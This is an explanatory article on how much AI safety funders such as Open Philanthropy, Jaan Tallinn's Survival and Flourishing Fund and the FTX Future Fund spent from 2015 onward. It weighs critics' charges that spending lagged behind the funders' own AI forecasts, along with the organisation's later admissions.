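# Did AI safety funders spend too slowly before 2023?

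## The funders and what they spent on AI safety from 2015

AI safety is a field of research and policy aimed at preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence, especially from the more capable systems that companies hope to build. Technical researchers study how to make AI systems do what people intend and how to test whether they do. Others in the field work on government policy, forecasting, or field-building, which means recruiting and training newcomers. For most of the field's short history, a handful of wealthy donors paid for much of this work. Most had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where their money and time will do the most good.

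From 2015 the largest of these donors took seriously the idea that transformative AI might arrive within decades. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Yet each year they gave only a small share of their capital to making such AI safe. Critics think they should have given more. Defenders reply that there was little worth funding, that some grants could have sped up dangerous AI, that being selective kept the research good, or that the money would do more later. Judging this dispute requires knowing how much the funders gave, but published totals for the same funder in the same year differ by as much as a factor of six.

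### Who gave the money

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz started the foundation Good Ventures in 2011 with the fortune Moskovitz made as a co-founder of Facebook and later of the software company Asana. Open Philanthropy finds and investigates possible grants and recommends to Good Ventures which ones to make. It grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007. Open Philanthropy began to fund work on AI in 2015 and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. AI has always been one of its many causes, alongside malaria, farm animal welfare and pandemics.

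Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, is the field's other large long-term donor. In 2017, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, he funded a grants programme at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, and since 2019 he has been the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. His fortune is about $900 million, less than a tenth of Moskovitz's.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which the Centre for Effective Altruism set up in 2017, makes small grants to individuals and new projects. Its median AI safety grant is about $25,000, compared with $257,000 at Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the fund's money in 2022, so adding the two funders' spending together counts some dollars twice.

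The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By August it had granted about $32 million to AI safety projects, though some of that money may never have reached the grantees. The fund closed in November, when FTX went bankrupt.

A few single gifts fall outside all of these. In 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. In 2021, an anonymous donor gave $15.6 million in cryptocurrency to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations. That year the Future of Life Institute also received cryptocurrency then worth $665 million. The totals below leave out this last gift because it is several times larger than anything else in this history and would obscure the other spending.

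### The 2016 announcement

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy would make the subject a major priority that year, partly because he saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He judged it by Open Philanthropy's three tests for every cause: how important it is, how much others neglect it, and whether money can make progress on it. He was confident that the risk was neglected. The few organisations working on it had little contact with mainstream machine learning, Musk had turned his attention and much of his funding to OpenAI (then a nonprofit), and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale. His biggest reservation had long been about the third test, because work on a technology that might be a century away "could easily be futile", but by 2016 he had come to think that some useful work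 was possible.

Karnofsky called the announced commitment a bigger bet than Open Philanthropy was placing on any other cause that year, but "not necessarily in terms of funding", because he was not sure that the staff would find very large funding opportunities. The commitment was of senior people's time, which he described as scarcer than money. Critics who treat the post as a promise to spend a large sum are therefore misreading it. However, the post also includes the view that some existing organisations had substantial room for more funding, and that 20 years is an urgent horizon for a philanthropist, given how long fields take to grow.

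The early grants fit this cautious description. By October 2016, Open Philanthropy had given about $7.5 million to AI safety in total, according to a report in the Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Of this, $5.5 million went to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, a later account by Berger and Oehlsen, two of the organisation's leaders, describes the strategy of those years as supporting academic research, new institutions and the training of future experts. In 2017, Open Philanthropy made a much larger grant of $30 million to OpenAI and gave $3.75 million to MIRI.

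### The yearly totals

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) is the earliest attempt to add up spending across the whole field. It gives totals of $1.75 million for 2014, $3.3 million for 2015 and $6.6 million for 2016. Nearly all of the 2014 money was at two organisations, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. By 2016, more than 50 organisations had some programme on AI safety. The totals are based on budgets, so they count money in the year organisations spent it, regardless of when donors promised it. They include safety researchers at companies such as Google DeepMind, at a guessed cost of $300,000 each. They leave out ordinary computer science on related problems, such as proving that software behaves as its designers specified.

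For 2017, people usually quote about $9 million from the same source. This was a forecast made in February of that year, which its author called a very loose guess. A chart in the same post shows $10.5 million. Most of the difference seems to come from $1 million that the author tentatively added, only in the charts, for the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation. Without it, the separate items add up to about $9 million.

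A grant is counted in full in the year it is made, while the budget count covers only what organisations spend in a given year. This is why the field could spend $9 million in a year when one funder gave $34 million in just two grants. The $5.5 million grant for the Berkeley centre, for example, all belongs to 2016, but the budget count puts the centre at $50,000 in 2016 and a forecast $500,000 in 2017, because it had barely begun to hire. The gap is largest for OpenAI. It received a $30 million grant, and the budget count puts its safety team at about $450,000 in 2017. Most of that grant supported a company-sized laboratory whose main business was building AI, and whether to call all of it safety spending is a matter of judgement.

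The next widely quoted figure is $40 million for 2019, from 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021). 80,000 Hours is a careers charity within the effective altruism movement, and its estimate covers only money from that movement. It averaged Open Philanthropy's grants from 2017 to 2019, then added a share of the $30 million a year it guessed that all smaller donors gave to long-term causes and to the movement itself. The 2019 figure therefore presumably includes $10 million, a third of the OpenAI grant. The rise from $9 million to $40 million in two years is partly due to counting grants instead of budgets, so it doesn't show that research grew fourfold.

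*Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, a statistical analysis of the 107 grants listed under AI risk in Open Philanthropy's database, fits a straight line to the yearly totals from 2015 to 2021. The line rises by about $9 million a year, in 2020 dollars. Its slope and its forecast for 2025 imply that it rises from about $3 million in 2015 to about $59 million in 2021, averaging about $31 million a year. The fit is loose, with the line accounting for only about 40% of the variation between years. If there were no real trend, seven data points would still produce a slope this steep about one time in nine.

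The table shows these figures in millions of dollars. The trend column contains values from the fitted line, not the amounts Open Philanthropy gave in those years.

| Year | Open Philanthropy, AI safety | Its trend line (2020 dollars) | The field | What the field figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | part of one joint grant round | 3 | 3.3 | Budgets of organisations |
| 2016 | 7.5 (all grants up to October) | 12 | 6.6 | Budgets of organisations |
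| 2017 | 34 or more | 22 | 9 to 10.5 | Budgets, as forecast in February |
| 2018 | no separate total | 31 | no total | |
| 2019 | most of the field's 40 | 40 | 40 | Effective altruists' grants, with a three-year average for Open Philanthropy |
| 2020 | no separate total | 50 | 10 to 50 | The philosopher Toby Ord's range for spending on AI risk |
| 2021 | no separate total | 59 | no total | |
| 2022 | about 45 (technical only, without evaluations) | | 77 or more | Those grants plus the FTX Future Fund's |
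| 2023 | 46 | | 80 | Open Philanthropy, Survival and Flourishing Fund, Long-Term Future Fund |
| 2024 | 64 | | 111 | The same three, plus smaller donors and some government and company programmes |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from a count of the funders' public grant records, with 2024 data as of January 2025. Much of the increase in the field column between those two years comes from the longer list of donors. The total for the same three funds was about $81 million in 2024, practically unchanged from 2023. Open Philanthropy gave more, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving fell from $30 million to $13 million.

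None of the later rows includes what AI companies spent on their own safety teams. DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller firm Conjecture together spent an estimated $32 million a year around 2023, according to a rough model with a range of $19 million to $54 million. That would be a large addition to the field's funding, but it came from company profits and investment, so it is little evidence of whether philanthropists were slow.

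### The capital behind the grants

In 2015 Forbes put Moskovitz's wealth at $8 billion. 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* roughly estimated that by 2021 it had grown 2.6 times, to about $21 billion. It also estimated that all donors, including the founders of FTX, had committed about $46 billion to effective altruist causes of every kind, up from about $10 billion in 2015. The whole movement was giving away about $420 million a year, or roughly 1% of that capital.

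AI safety received a small part of the movement's giving, which was itself a small share of the wealth behind it. The $40 million for AI safety in 2019 was 10% of the movement's giving, while global health received 44%. If all $40 million had come from Moskovitz and Tuna, it would have been 0.5% of their 2015 fortune of $8 billion, or 0.2% of their 2021 fortune. The $7.5 million that Open Philanthropy had given by October 2016 was less than 0.1% of the 2015 fortune. These percentages may make the spending look slower than it was, because the wealth was mostly shares, whose price could fall (by about 2023, estimates of Moskovitz's fortune were nearer $12 billion), and its owners meant it for many causes. They also meant to give all of it away within their lifetimes, which allows for decades of giving.

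In 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund spent $30 million on AI safety, equal to about 3% of Tallinn's fortune. Open Philanthropy spent $46 million, or about 0.4% of Moskovitz's. The 3% is slightly too high because the fund has other donors, but Tallinn, with less than a tenth of Moskovitz's money, still gave roughly eight times as large a share of it.

Open Philanthropy's total budget also limited what it could do for AI. Its giving across all causes rose from about $30 million a year in 2014 and 2015 to between $200 million and $300 million by 2017. 80,000 Hours reports that it then chose to hold the total steady for several years while it assessed its results and built up its staff. During those years, it could spend more on AI safety only by spending less on other causes. Many people in the movement would have accepted that trade. At a 2020 meeting of its leading figures, the average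 view was that 28% of the movement's resources should go to AI. 80,000 Hours estimated the actual share at 13%, counting both money and people's work. Many of those at the meeting worked for organisations with long-term aims, which probably raised the 28% figure.

### Why the figures for 2024 disagree

Open Philanthropy gave $28 million, about $50 million or $63.6 million to AI safety in 2024, depending on the source, and all three figures can be right.

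The lowest figure is one reader's count of technical safety grants in the public database, made with about two months of the year still to go. It leaves out policy work and most of the money for training technical researchers, which came from a separate field-building budget. It also leaves out grants that Open Philanthropy had approved but not yet published, as a member of its staff pointed out in reply.

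Open Philanthropy committed about $50 million to technical safety research over the full year 2024, by its own figure in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025). Berger thought this pace too slow in retrospect. The earlier count covers nearly the same spending, and the $22 million difference seems to come mostly from the dates of the two counts and from unpublished grants.

The $63.6 million comes from the January 2025 count in the table above. That count covers AI safety in general, including some organisations that do no technical research, but it still relies on what Open Philanthropy had published by then. An earlier projection, based on past giving, was $80 million for the year.

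Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the commitments for 2024 at $168 million across technical safety, security and field-building. This is six times the lowest figure, probably more because it covers a broader category than because it was published later. The broader figure is arguably the fairer one for judging whether funders were slow, since training researchers was a central part of the strategy from the start. However, no one has published an equally broad figure for the years before 2023.

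The public database is also becoming a less reliable guide to Open Philanthropy's spending. It generally omits money from donors other than Good Ventures, who supplied about 15% of what Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, according to Berger. *Historical EA funding data* (2025), which tracks the movement's giving over time, replaced its 2024 and 2025 entries for Open Philanthropy with totals that include unpublished grants, and warns that the new figures aren't comparable with earlier years. A graph that combines the two kinds of total will show a surge in 2024 even if spending did not surge.

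### Was there a ramp-up in 2023?

Public interest in AI risk rose sharply in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but Open Philanthropy's technical grants peaked in 2022 and then fell, according to the late-2024 count of its database. Excluding grants for evaluations (tests of what AI models can do and how they behave), they fell by about 80% between 2022 and 2024. The phrase "2023 ramp-up" is therefore wrong for these grants.

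That 80% is too high, because the count for 2024 was incomplete. Evaluations made up 68% of the $28 million, which leaves about $9 million for everything else. A fall of 80% to that level implies about $45 million in 2022. Berger's later figures for 2024 are $50 million for all technical research, including about $25 million for benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. That leaves about $25 million for the rest, so the fall was probably closer to 45%, though the categories may not match exactly. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, a review from 2023, also warns that some grants pay out over several years. A funder that makes several of these in one year appears to cut back in the next, even if its grantees have as much to spend as before. Still, a fall of nearly half is hard to reconcile with a ramp-up.

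The wider count for AI safety, $46 million in 2023, shows no surge either. It is below the $59 million the trend line had reached by 2021, although the two counts sort grants differently and the line is in 2020 dollars. The FTX Future Fund no longer existed, and the Long-Term Future Fund was short of money. In September 2023 one of its managers reported a funding gap of $450,000 a month.

Funding from other sources did rise in 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $30 million, more than it had given to AI safety in the previous four years combined. The British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable models. The National Science Foundation, which funds research for the US government, planned to spend $20 million on AI safety over 2023 and 2024, a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy. Late in the year, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum, a body that several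 large AI companies belong to, each announced a $10 million fund. Much of the money announced in 2023 reached researchers only later.

Open Philanthropy expanded its own AI safety funding in 2025. Its combined commitments to technical safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, Coefficient Giving reports. Early in 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical work in *A Call for AI Safety Research* and expected to spend about $40 million on them in five months, nearly as much as it had committed to technical research in all of 2024. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed over $60 million to reducing AI risk in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024.

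### Giving in 2026

Funders now commit much larger sums. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026 to technical safety, security and field-building. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. That is also more than the total for every AI safety grant Open Philanthropy made from 2017 until at least 2023, which was roughly $336 million according to a count of the public database that uses a narrower definition. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) expects a further $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and $100 million from the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic Ventures. With smaller funds included, its estimates total almost $1.8 billion for the year, though some money passes through two funders and is counted twice.

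## The charge that spending lagged behind the funders' own forecasts

Critics think Open Philanthropy's grants didn't match its published forecasts and warnings about AI, which seemed to call for urgency. Without that mismatch, a low spending rate wouldn't be a mistake in itself, since a foundation may reasonably keep its money for later. These critics take the forecasts as given, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that the forecasts were badly wrong.

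### The argument

Put together from its various critics, the argument has five premises:

1. Open Philanthropy gave transformative AI a real chance of arriving within two decades.
2. It thought that such AI could cause a global catastrophe.
3. Its donors had billions of dollars that they had not yet given away.
4. Hardly anyone else was paying for AI safety.
5. Early money does more good than late money, because researchers take years to train and organisations take years to build.

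The critics conclude that the funders should have spent much more, and sooner.

In 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. In a passage that Berger quotes, he also warned of "potentially globally catastrophic consequences" from misuse or a major accident. Open Philanthropy's list of its staff's key writings on AI starts with a 2015 report on the risks and includes several long studies of how AI might escape human control. Whether 10% counts as "a real chance" is a judgement. It would be a high probability for a catastrophe, but it is a low one for a deadline, because it is compatible with a 90% chance that the funders had more than 20 years.

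At least one member of Open Philanthropy's staff shared the critics' view that spending should depend on such forecasts. In *AMA*, a written question-and-answer session with forum readers, Ajeya Cotra agreed that it was "a big deal" whether transformative AI would come in 2050 or in 2032, and said that the answer would affect Open Philanthropy's priorities. Cotra had written the organisation's best-known forecast, published in 2020, and was then investigating whether transformative AI would come much earlier than it implied.

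The funders also did have billions unspent, though the amount is uncertain. *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* reports that in November 2022 Moskovitz said Bloomberg's estimate of his wealth looked about right, except that it missed about $3 billion held in foundations, and that the Forbes estimate was only about half of Bloomberg's. Using the Forbes figure that year would therefore have made the spending rate look at least twice as high as it was. 80,000 Hours found that much of the growth in the movement's capital came in 2020 and 2021, so it is unfair to judge the funders' spending in 2016 against their wealth in 2021, though they had billions in 2016 too.

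No one seems to dispute that the field had few other donors, either. Berger agrees that few other philanthropists were paying attention to AI risk in 2015. But this helps the critics less than it seems to, because although an extra dollar could do a lot in a neglected field, few organisations there are ready to take it.

Much of the argument rests on a judgement that early money matters most. Karnofsky accepted a version of this in 2016, when he called 20 years an urgent horizon because fields grow slowly. In 2025 Berger described Open Philanthropy's early views on AI, and the field-building it paid for, as "very prescient in hindsight". An organisation that thinks its early field-building went so well has some reason to wish it had done more. But a second $10 million might not have done as much as the first, because the first grants may have gone to the few people who were ready for them.

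Someone could accept all five premises and still reject the conclusion. The conclusion also requires that the extra money would have bought something useful and safe, and that it would not have bought more if spent later. Most of the disagreement between the critics and Open Philanthropy's defenders is about these further claims.

### Who has made the charge, and about which years

The clearest public versions of the charge date from 2023 or later, and most criticise spending at the time they were written. Milder signs appeared in 2021, when 80,000 Hours thought that the movement's surplus of money relative to people had grown since 2015, at least in absolute terms, and moved slightly towards the view that donors should give now instead of investing to give later. A later quantitative model, *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, supports spending more now.

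An open dispute began in January 2023. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy had paused most new commitments to its longtermist causes, which aim to protect the long-run future, chiefly from AI and pandemics. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, explained that staff had set a new budget by calculating how much they could spend each year if the money for these causes had to last another 20 to 50 years, and using the answer as a rough guide.

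Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, an AI safety researcher, replied the next day that these periods looked very conservative now that many people's AI timelines had shortened. Cirstea asked why Open Philanthropy had not considered spending at least the AI part of the money within five to ten years. Robi Rahman, another reader, argued that it makes no sense to spread funding over 50 years if AI as capable as humans arrives in 20.

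Karnofsky replied in March that spending everything in under 20 years would not obviously be right, even for someone whose median date for transformative AI was well under 20 years away. He thought extra money might be valuable in a "crunch time" shortly before transformative AI arrived, when funders would understand the situation much better. He also saw even a 10% to 25% chance of longer timelines as some reason to hold money back. He accepted that faster spending would be justified if the available grants were good enough at a lower funding bar, but after looking over a ranked list of past grants, he didn't think they were. The ranking was private, so outsiders could not check this.

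The critics' strongest evidence is an estimate in Karnofsky's own post, not anything they wrote in reply. He estimated that, under the new policy, longtermist spending would have to roughly double to use up the money in about 20 years. So in early 2023 Open Philanthropy was planning to spend at about half that rate, and in earlier years it was probably even further below it. Its spending had been rising until then, and its assets had recently fallen by half, according to Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*. In 2021 it was therefore giving away less money than in early 2023, out of a much larger fortune.

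The same annual review, from March 2024, set off the next exchange. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy would keep its higher funding bar and aim to roughly double its spending on global catastrophic risks over the next few years, if it could find good enough opportunities. Cirstea called these plans "far too conservative" for AI, and gave some rough figures:

- Open Philanthropy had probably spent at most $150 million on AI risk in the past year, so doubling would bring it to at most $300 million.
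- It could in principle spend more than $20 billion in total, which made the current rate less than 1% a year and the doubled rate less than 2%.
- Many of the people who had thought most about the question expected AI as capable as humans within ten years, and a good share of them within five.

Cirstea also doubted that there was a shortage of things to fund at $300 million a year, and suggested field-building, independent research and using AI to automate safety research. Cirstea disclosed a possible bias from working on AI risk and having a personal interest in Open Philanthropy's funding.

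Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance and policy and posts as lukeprog, replied that the main reason for the low spending was "lack of staff capacity", at least for the time being. The organisation was trying hard to hire but not finding enough qualified people. Karnofsky had argued a year before that the money would do more good later. Muehlhauser did not make that argument or otherwise defend the rate of spending, and he invited anyone who wanted faster spending to encourage people to apply for the jobs. Another reader pointed out that a funder short of staff could also give away more dollars per hour of staff time, for example by making larger grants. That would mean less scrutiny of each dollar, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how much good the scrutiny does.

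Both exchanges are about plans for 2023 and later. For earlier years, they are mainly evidence of how Open Philanthropy's staff thought about the pace of spending when asked directly. Two senior people gave different main reasons for that pace within about a year of each other.

### How fast the field would have to grow

In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn made the most concrete case that the field was too small. He had recently founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and admitted to being biased in favour of new organisations.

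Hobbhahn guessed that 100 to 500 people were working full-time on alignment (making AI do what people intend), and compared this with the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people, and the Apollo programme, which employed about 400,000. If alignment is about as hard as those projects, the field would need to grow roughly a thousandfold. (The extremes of these figures give a range of 260-fold to 4,000-fold.) Cotra's latest public median for transformative AI was then about 2040, which left some 15 years. Growing a thousandfold in that time means growing tenfold every five years, or by nearly 60% a year.

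Hobbhahn thought this was too slow, partly because transformative AI seemed more likely to arrive by 2033. Hobbhahn also wanted the first hundredfold growth within three to five years, so that people could build expertise and do research that is slow to produce results. Hobbhahn therefore preferred tenfold growth every two years, or more than tripling every year. Moving the date to 2033 would only require tenfold growth about every three years, and the faster rate comes from wanting the growth early. Hobbhahn thought existing organisations might manage a tenfold increase in four years, but that doing it in two would probably require new ones.

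Hobbhahn warned that this part of the post was speculative, and the comparison with the Manhattan Project is weak. Most of the project's workers built and ran factories, so its headcount is a poor guide to how many researchers a hard scientific problem needs. But the arithmetic does show how earlier growth could have helped. If the field had been ten times larger in 2023, it would have needed to grow only a hundredfold by 2040, or tenfold every seven and a half years, which is much closer to a pace that lets organisations train people properly. Someone who thinks the field needs to grow only fivefold in total has far less reason to regret the slow start.

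The evidence about applicants is more direct. Apollo was hiring, and Hobbhahn estimated that many more candidates met a reasonable standard than it could take on, perhaps enough to staff a handful of new organisations. Training programmes were also turning away people who could have contributed. Hobbhahn guessed that the field had between 2 and 20 times as many capable people as places for them, depending on how much training one counts as reasonable, but admitted to having no solid method for this estimate. A surplus in September 2023 doesn't show that there was one in 2018, because public interest in AI had grown enormously in the meantime and many of the applicants may have been new to the field.

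Hobbhahn also argued against keeping a "war chest" for the final years before transformative AI. Even a funder that wanted to spend more than half of its money in the last year would need capable people to spend it on, and they would need training beforehand. This is the best argument for the premise that early money matters most, because it holds even if Karnofsky is right about crunch time. But it supports spending on people more than spending in general.

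The post stopped short of attacking the funders. Hobbhahn guessed that they had the money and would support new groups that met their standards. Hobbhahn also proposed a standard starter grant of $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year, for teams of up to five. Hobbhahn was unsure what had caused the shortage of places, but listed possible causes including the FTX collapse, a lack of people able to found organisations, a lack of good projects, and caution among funders after earlier bets had disappointed them. As a result, funders might have been waiting for good proposals while potential founders waited for signs of funding.

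Those who replied disagreed about what was holding the field back. Thomas Kwa, a commenter, said that it was a lack of money, which had led two established safety organisations to limit their hiring, and that Open Philanthropy was spending less than before FTX collapsed. Kwa later softened this claim because it was uncertain how much good the underfunded organisations were doing. Cotra, by then in charge of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants, replied that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more but did not have the staff to assess every plausible grant. It was also warier of new organisations with inexperienced founders than of academic research or training grants. Linch, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, guessed that staff and strategy were the main limits at Open Philanthropy, but was not sure that it was trying very hard to hire. Linch also thought it might be deliberately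 saving money for later.

### Complaints about policy funding

Other critics think that Open Philanthropy funded the wrong things, or refused to fund the right ones, especially in AI policy. These complaints mostly date from around 2024 and relate only indirectly to the pace of spending. A funder that rules out whole kinds of work will find fewer things to fund, and may then mistake its own restrictions for a lack of opportunities.

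Michael Dickens, a donor who publishes detailed reasoning about where to give, adopted a rule of thumb against funding anything that Open Philanthropy had funded. When a reader of Dickens's short posts found this bizarre, Dickens explained that Open Philanthropy seemed unwilling to fund policy groups that openly put the risk of human extinction first, or groups that worked against AI companies. But Dickens knew of no such strategy that Open Philanthropy had explicitly ruled out, and considered its support for a group only weak to moderate evidence against that group.

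Dickens relied partly on two other critics. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which supports the AI safety community, wrote that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was even slightly right of centre, and attributed this to Moskovitz's involvement with the Democratic Party. A commenter called Akash wrote that Open Philanthropy had tried to hold back several efforts to explain AI risk to policymakers in plain terms. As Akash understood it, Open Philanthropy thought the people involved were too inexperienced and might do harm. Akash added that this had become less severe over time, and credited Open Philanthropy with building the field.

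Muehlhauser disputed much of this. Good Ventures had said it was not the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy, but Muehlhauser described the limits as fuzzy and much narrower than Habryka claimed. Open Philanthropy regularly recommended such work to other donors, who had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for it. Muehlhauser's team had searched for years and found only a few promising groups. Several grantees regularly criticised the AI companies, though Muehlhauser thought such criticism was too rare.

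The two sides agree that some restrictions existed but disagree about how much they mattered. If Muehlhauser is right that other donors still had unspent money for good right-of-centre proposals, Good Ventures' restrictions can't have held back much spending. But a known restriction may also discourage people from founding right-of-centre groups, which a search for proposals would not detect. None of these critics estimated how much more Open Philanthropy would have spent before 2023 under different rules.

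### What Open Philanthropy has conceded

In March 2025 Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, agreed with part of the charge, writing that the 2024 rate of spending on technical safety research, about $50 million, "was too slow". He thought Open Philanthropy should have expanded its support for this work earlier and more aggressively, and that it was "now playing catchup".

Berger gave two main reasons. First, Open Philanthropy had found it difficult to hire qualified senior people. Its 2024 external search for an experienced technical researcher to lead these grants failed. Second, it had been disappointed with the results of its past spending on technical safety. Berger thought it had been too slow to see how progress in AI was changing what such research could achieve. Models had become capable enough for researchers to test predictions about dangerous behaviour by experiment and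 to try out countermeasures.

The admission also covers information security, which includes protecting AI models from theft. Open Philanthropy recognised its importance early, yet in recent years no one on its staff had clear responsibility for it. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy had "probably" been too slow to hire people dedicated to this work.

Critics can easily overstate this admission. Berger called only the 2024 rate too slow. Berger didn't say when "earlier" was, but the explanation that returns to technical work rose as language models improved suggests fairly recent years. Those could well include 2021 and 2022, but it is hard to include 2016, when no such models existed. Berger said nothing similar about policy work or field-building, and was proud of the early field-building.

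The disappointment with past grants counts against the charge for the earliest years. If the technical research Open Philanthropy funded achieved little, more of the same might have achieved little too. Critics could reply that the organisation had made few large grants for technical research, so it had little basis for giving up on it. The other reason, trouble with hiring, explains the slow spending but doesn't fully excuse it, because Open Philanthropy decided how early and how hard to recruit.

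The admission is credible because organisations seldom volunteer that they were wrong about their main task. But Berger was, by his own account, fairly new to running all of Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky had set the longtermist budget in 2023, so Berger was to some extent judging other people's decisions. He also left open the larger question of whether to advise Good Ventures to spend "significantly faster" on AI risk, which he wrote would depend partly on whether the staff could find enough good opportunities.

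That October, the organisation repeated the admission in Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). It said it had been "slow to act" on the view that better AI was raising the returns to technical safety research, and was still catching up. The article again admits misjudging those returns but omits the trouble with hiring. It also has a different purpose, which is to persuade other donors to join the field, partly so that they can correct the main funder's blind spots, and a past mistake is a useful example of one. The article mentions with approval the smaller AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which was already paying for some technical work before Open Philanthropy expanded its own.

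Coefficient Giving also considered the whole field still underfunded. It estimated that philanthropists gave $9 billion to $15 billion to limiting climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. This supports the critics' view that money was scarce relative to the danger. But Coefficient Giving says in the same article that there are "many more concrete opportunities" to help now than in the recent past, partly because AI has given researchers better tools and partly because its progress has drawn more qualified people into safety work. Defenders of the slow spending before 2023 make much the same argument.

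## The charge that the forecasts themselves were wrong

Yudkowsky thinks Open Philanthropy followed its own forecasts, and that the forecasts were bad. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, posted in December 2025, he argued that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists in Oxford had believed AI to be further off and safer than it was. In his view, they reached these beliefs by invalid reasoning, let them control funding, and promoted them at the expense of saner ones. He wrote about which people and ideas got support, and hardly at all about how much the funders spent. But the charge also bears on the pace of spending, because a funder that expected to have 30 years had less reason to hurry.

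### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky relies on two reports by Open Philanthropy's staff. Cotra's 2020 forecast, usually known as Bio Anchors, put the median arrival of AI about 30 years away. Yudkowsky remembers that the leaders who disagreed with Cotra mostly expected AI even later. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* estimated the chance of catastrophe at about 5%. Yudkowsky also remembers staff telling him in person that the two reports represented Open Philanthropy's view, and that such views would decide MIRI's chances of a grant. MIRI is his own organisation, so he has a stake in the matter.

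Carlsmith reached the 5% by multiplying the probabilities of six steps, all of which would have to happen by 2070. Yudkowsky calls this a "Multiple Stage Fallacy". Almost any event looks unlikely when divided into enough steps. For example, the probabilities of six steps that are each 60% likely multiply to about 5%. The multiplication is valid, but it misleads if the forecaster underestimates how much each step raises the probability of the next, or overlooks other routes to the same disaster.

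Open Philanthropy's staff said publicly that AI might come much sooner than the median forecast, but Yudkowsky counts this against them. He imagines a steamship that has hit an iceberg. One passenger shouts for everyone to get to the lifeboats, while somebody in a more expensive suit announces a 10% chance that the ship will sink as early as next week. The passengers stay where they are because the second speaker sounds reasonable.

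He said he would change his mind only if someone showed that, before ChatGPT, people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of the risk had real power over substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such views. Internal debate and forum posts by mid-level staff would not count. In a later exchange under the post, he explained why he chose ChatGPT as the cut-off. He thinks the staff were earnest but drifted towards opinions that wouldn't earn them contemptuous looks from the people they cared about, and that ChatGPT changed which opinions those were.

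That account of their motives is nearly impossible to test, because people who honestly found a 30-year median convincing would have published the same report. It is easier to check what the staff believed and whether those beliefs influenced the funding.

### The forecasts in date order

These are the main forecasts by Open Philanthropy's staff and their Oxford colleagues before ChatGPT.

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast |
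|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Karnofsky | Transformative AI: at least 10% within 20 years |
| 2017 | Eight people in an exercise at the Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Medians for AI as capable as humans: 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054, 2079 |
| 2020 | Cotra's report | Transformative AI: 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052, almost 80% by 2100 |
| 2021 | Carlsmith | Catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070: about 5% |
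| 2021 | Karnofsky | Transformative AI: at least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060, two in three by 2100 |
| 2022 | Cotra | Transformative AI: median 2040 |
| 2022 | Carlsmith | The same catastrophe by 2070: more than 10% |
| 2022 | Karnofsky | AI takeover: little sympathy for anyone confident that the odds are under 10% or over 90% |

The 10% of 2016 was a floor. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would put it at 1% or more. He looked at surveys of AI researchers but distrusted them, because he thought most people had answered off the cuff. He relied more on long conversations with three young machine-learning researchers who were his friends, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. With them he tried to list the technical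 problems that stood between the AI of the day and transformative AI. (Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic.)

Karnofsky also wrote that without this view AI would probably still have been a focus area, but not such a high priority. This fits poorly with Yudkowsky's account, because the priority Open Philanthropy gave AI depended from the start partly on the chance that it would come early, whatever the median forecast was.

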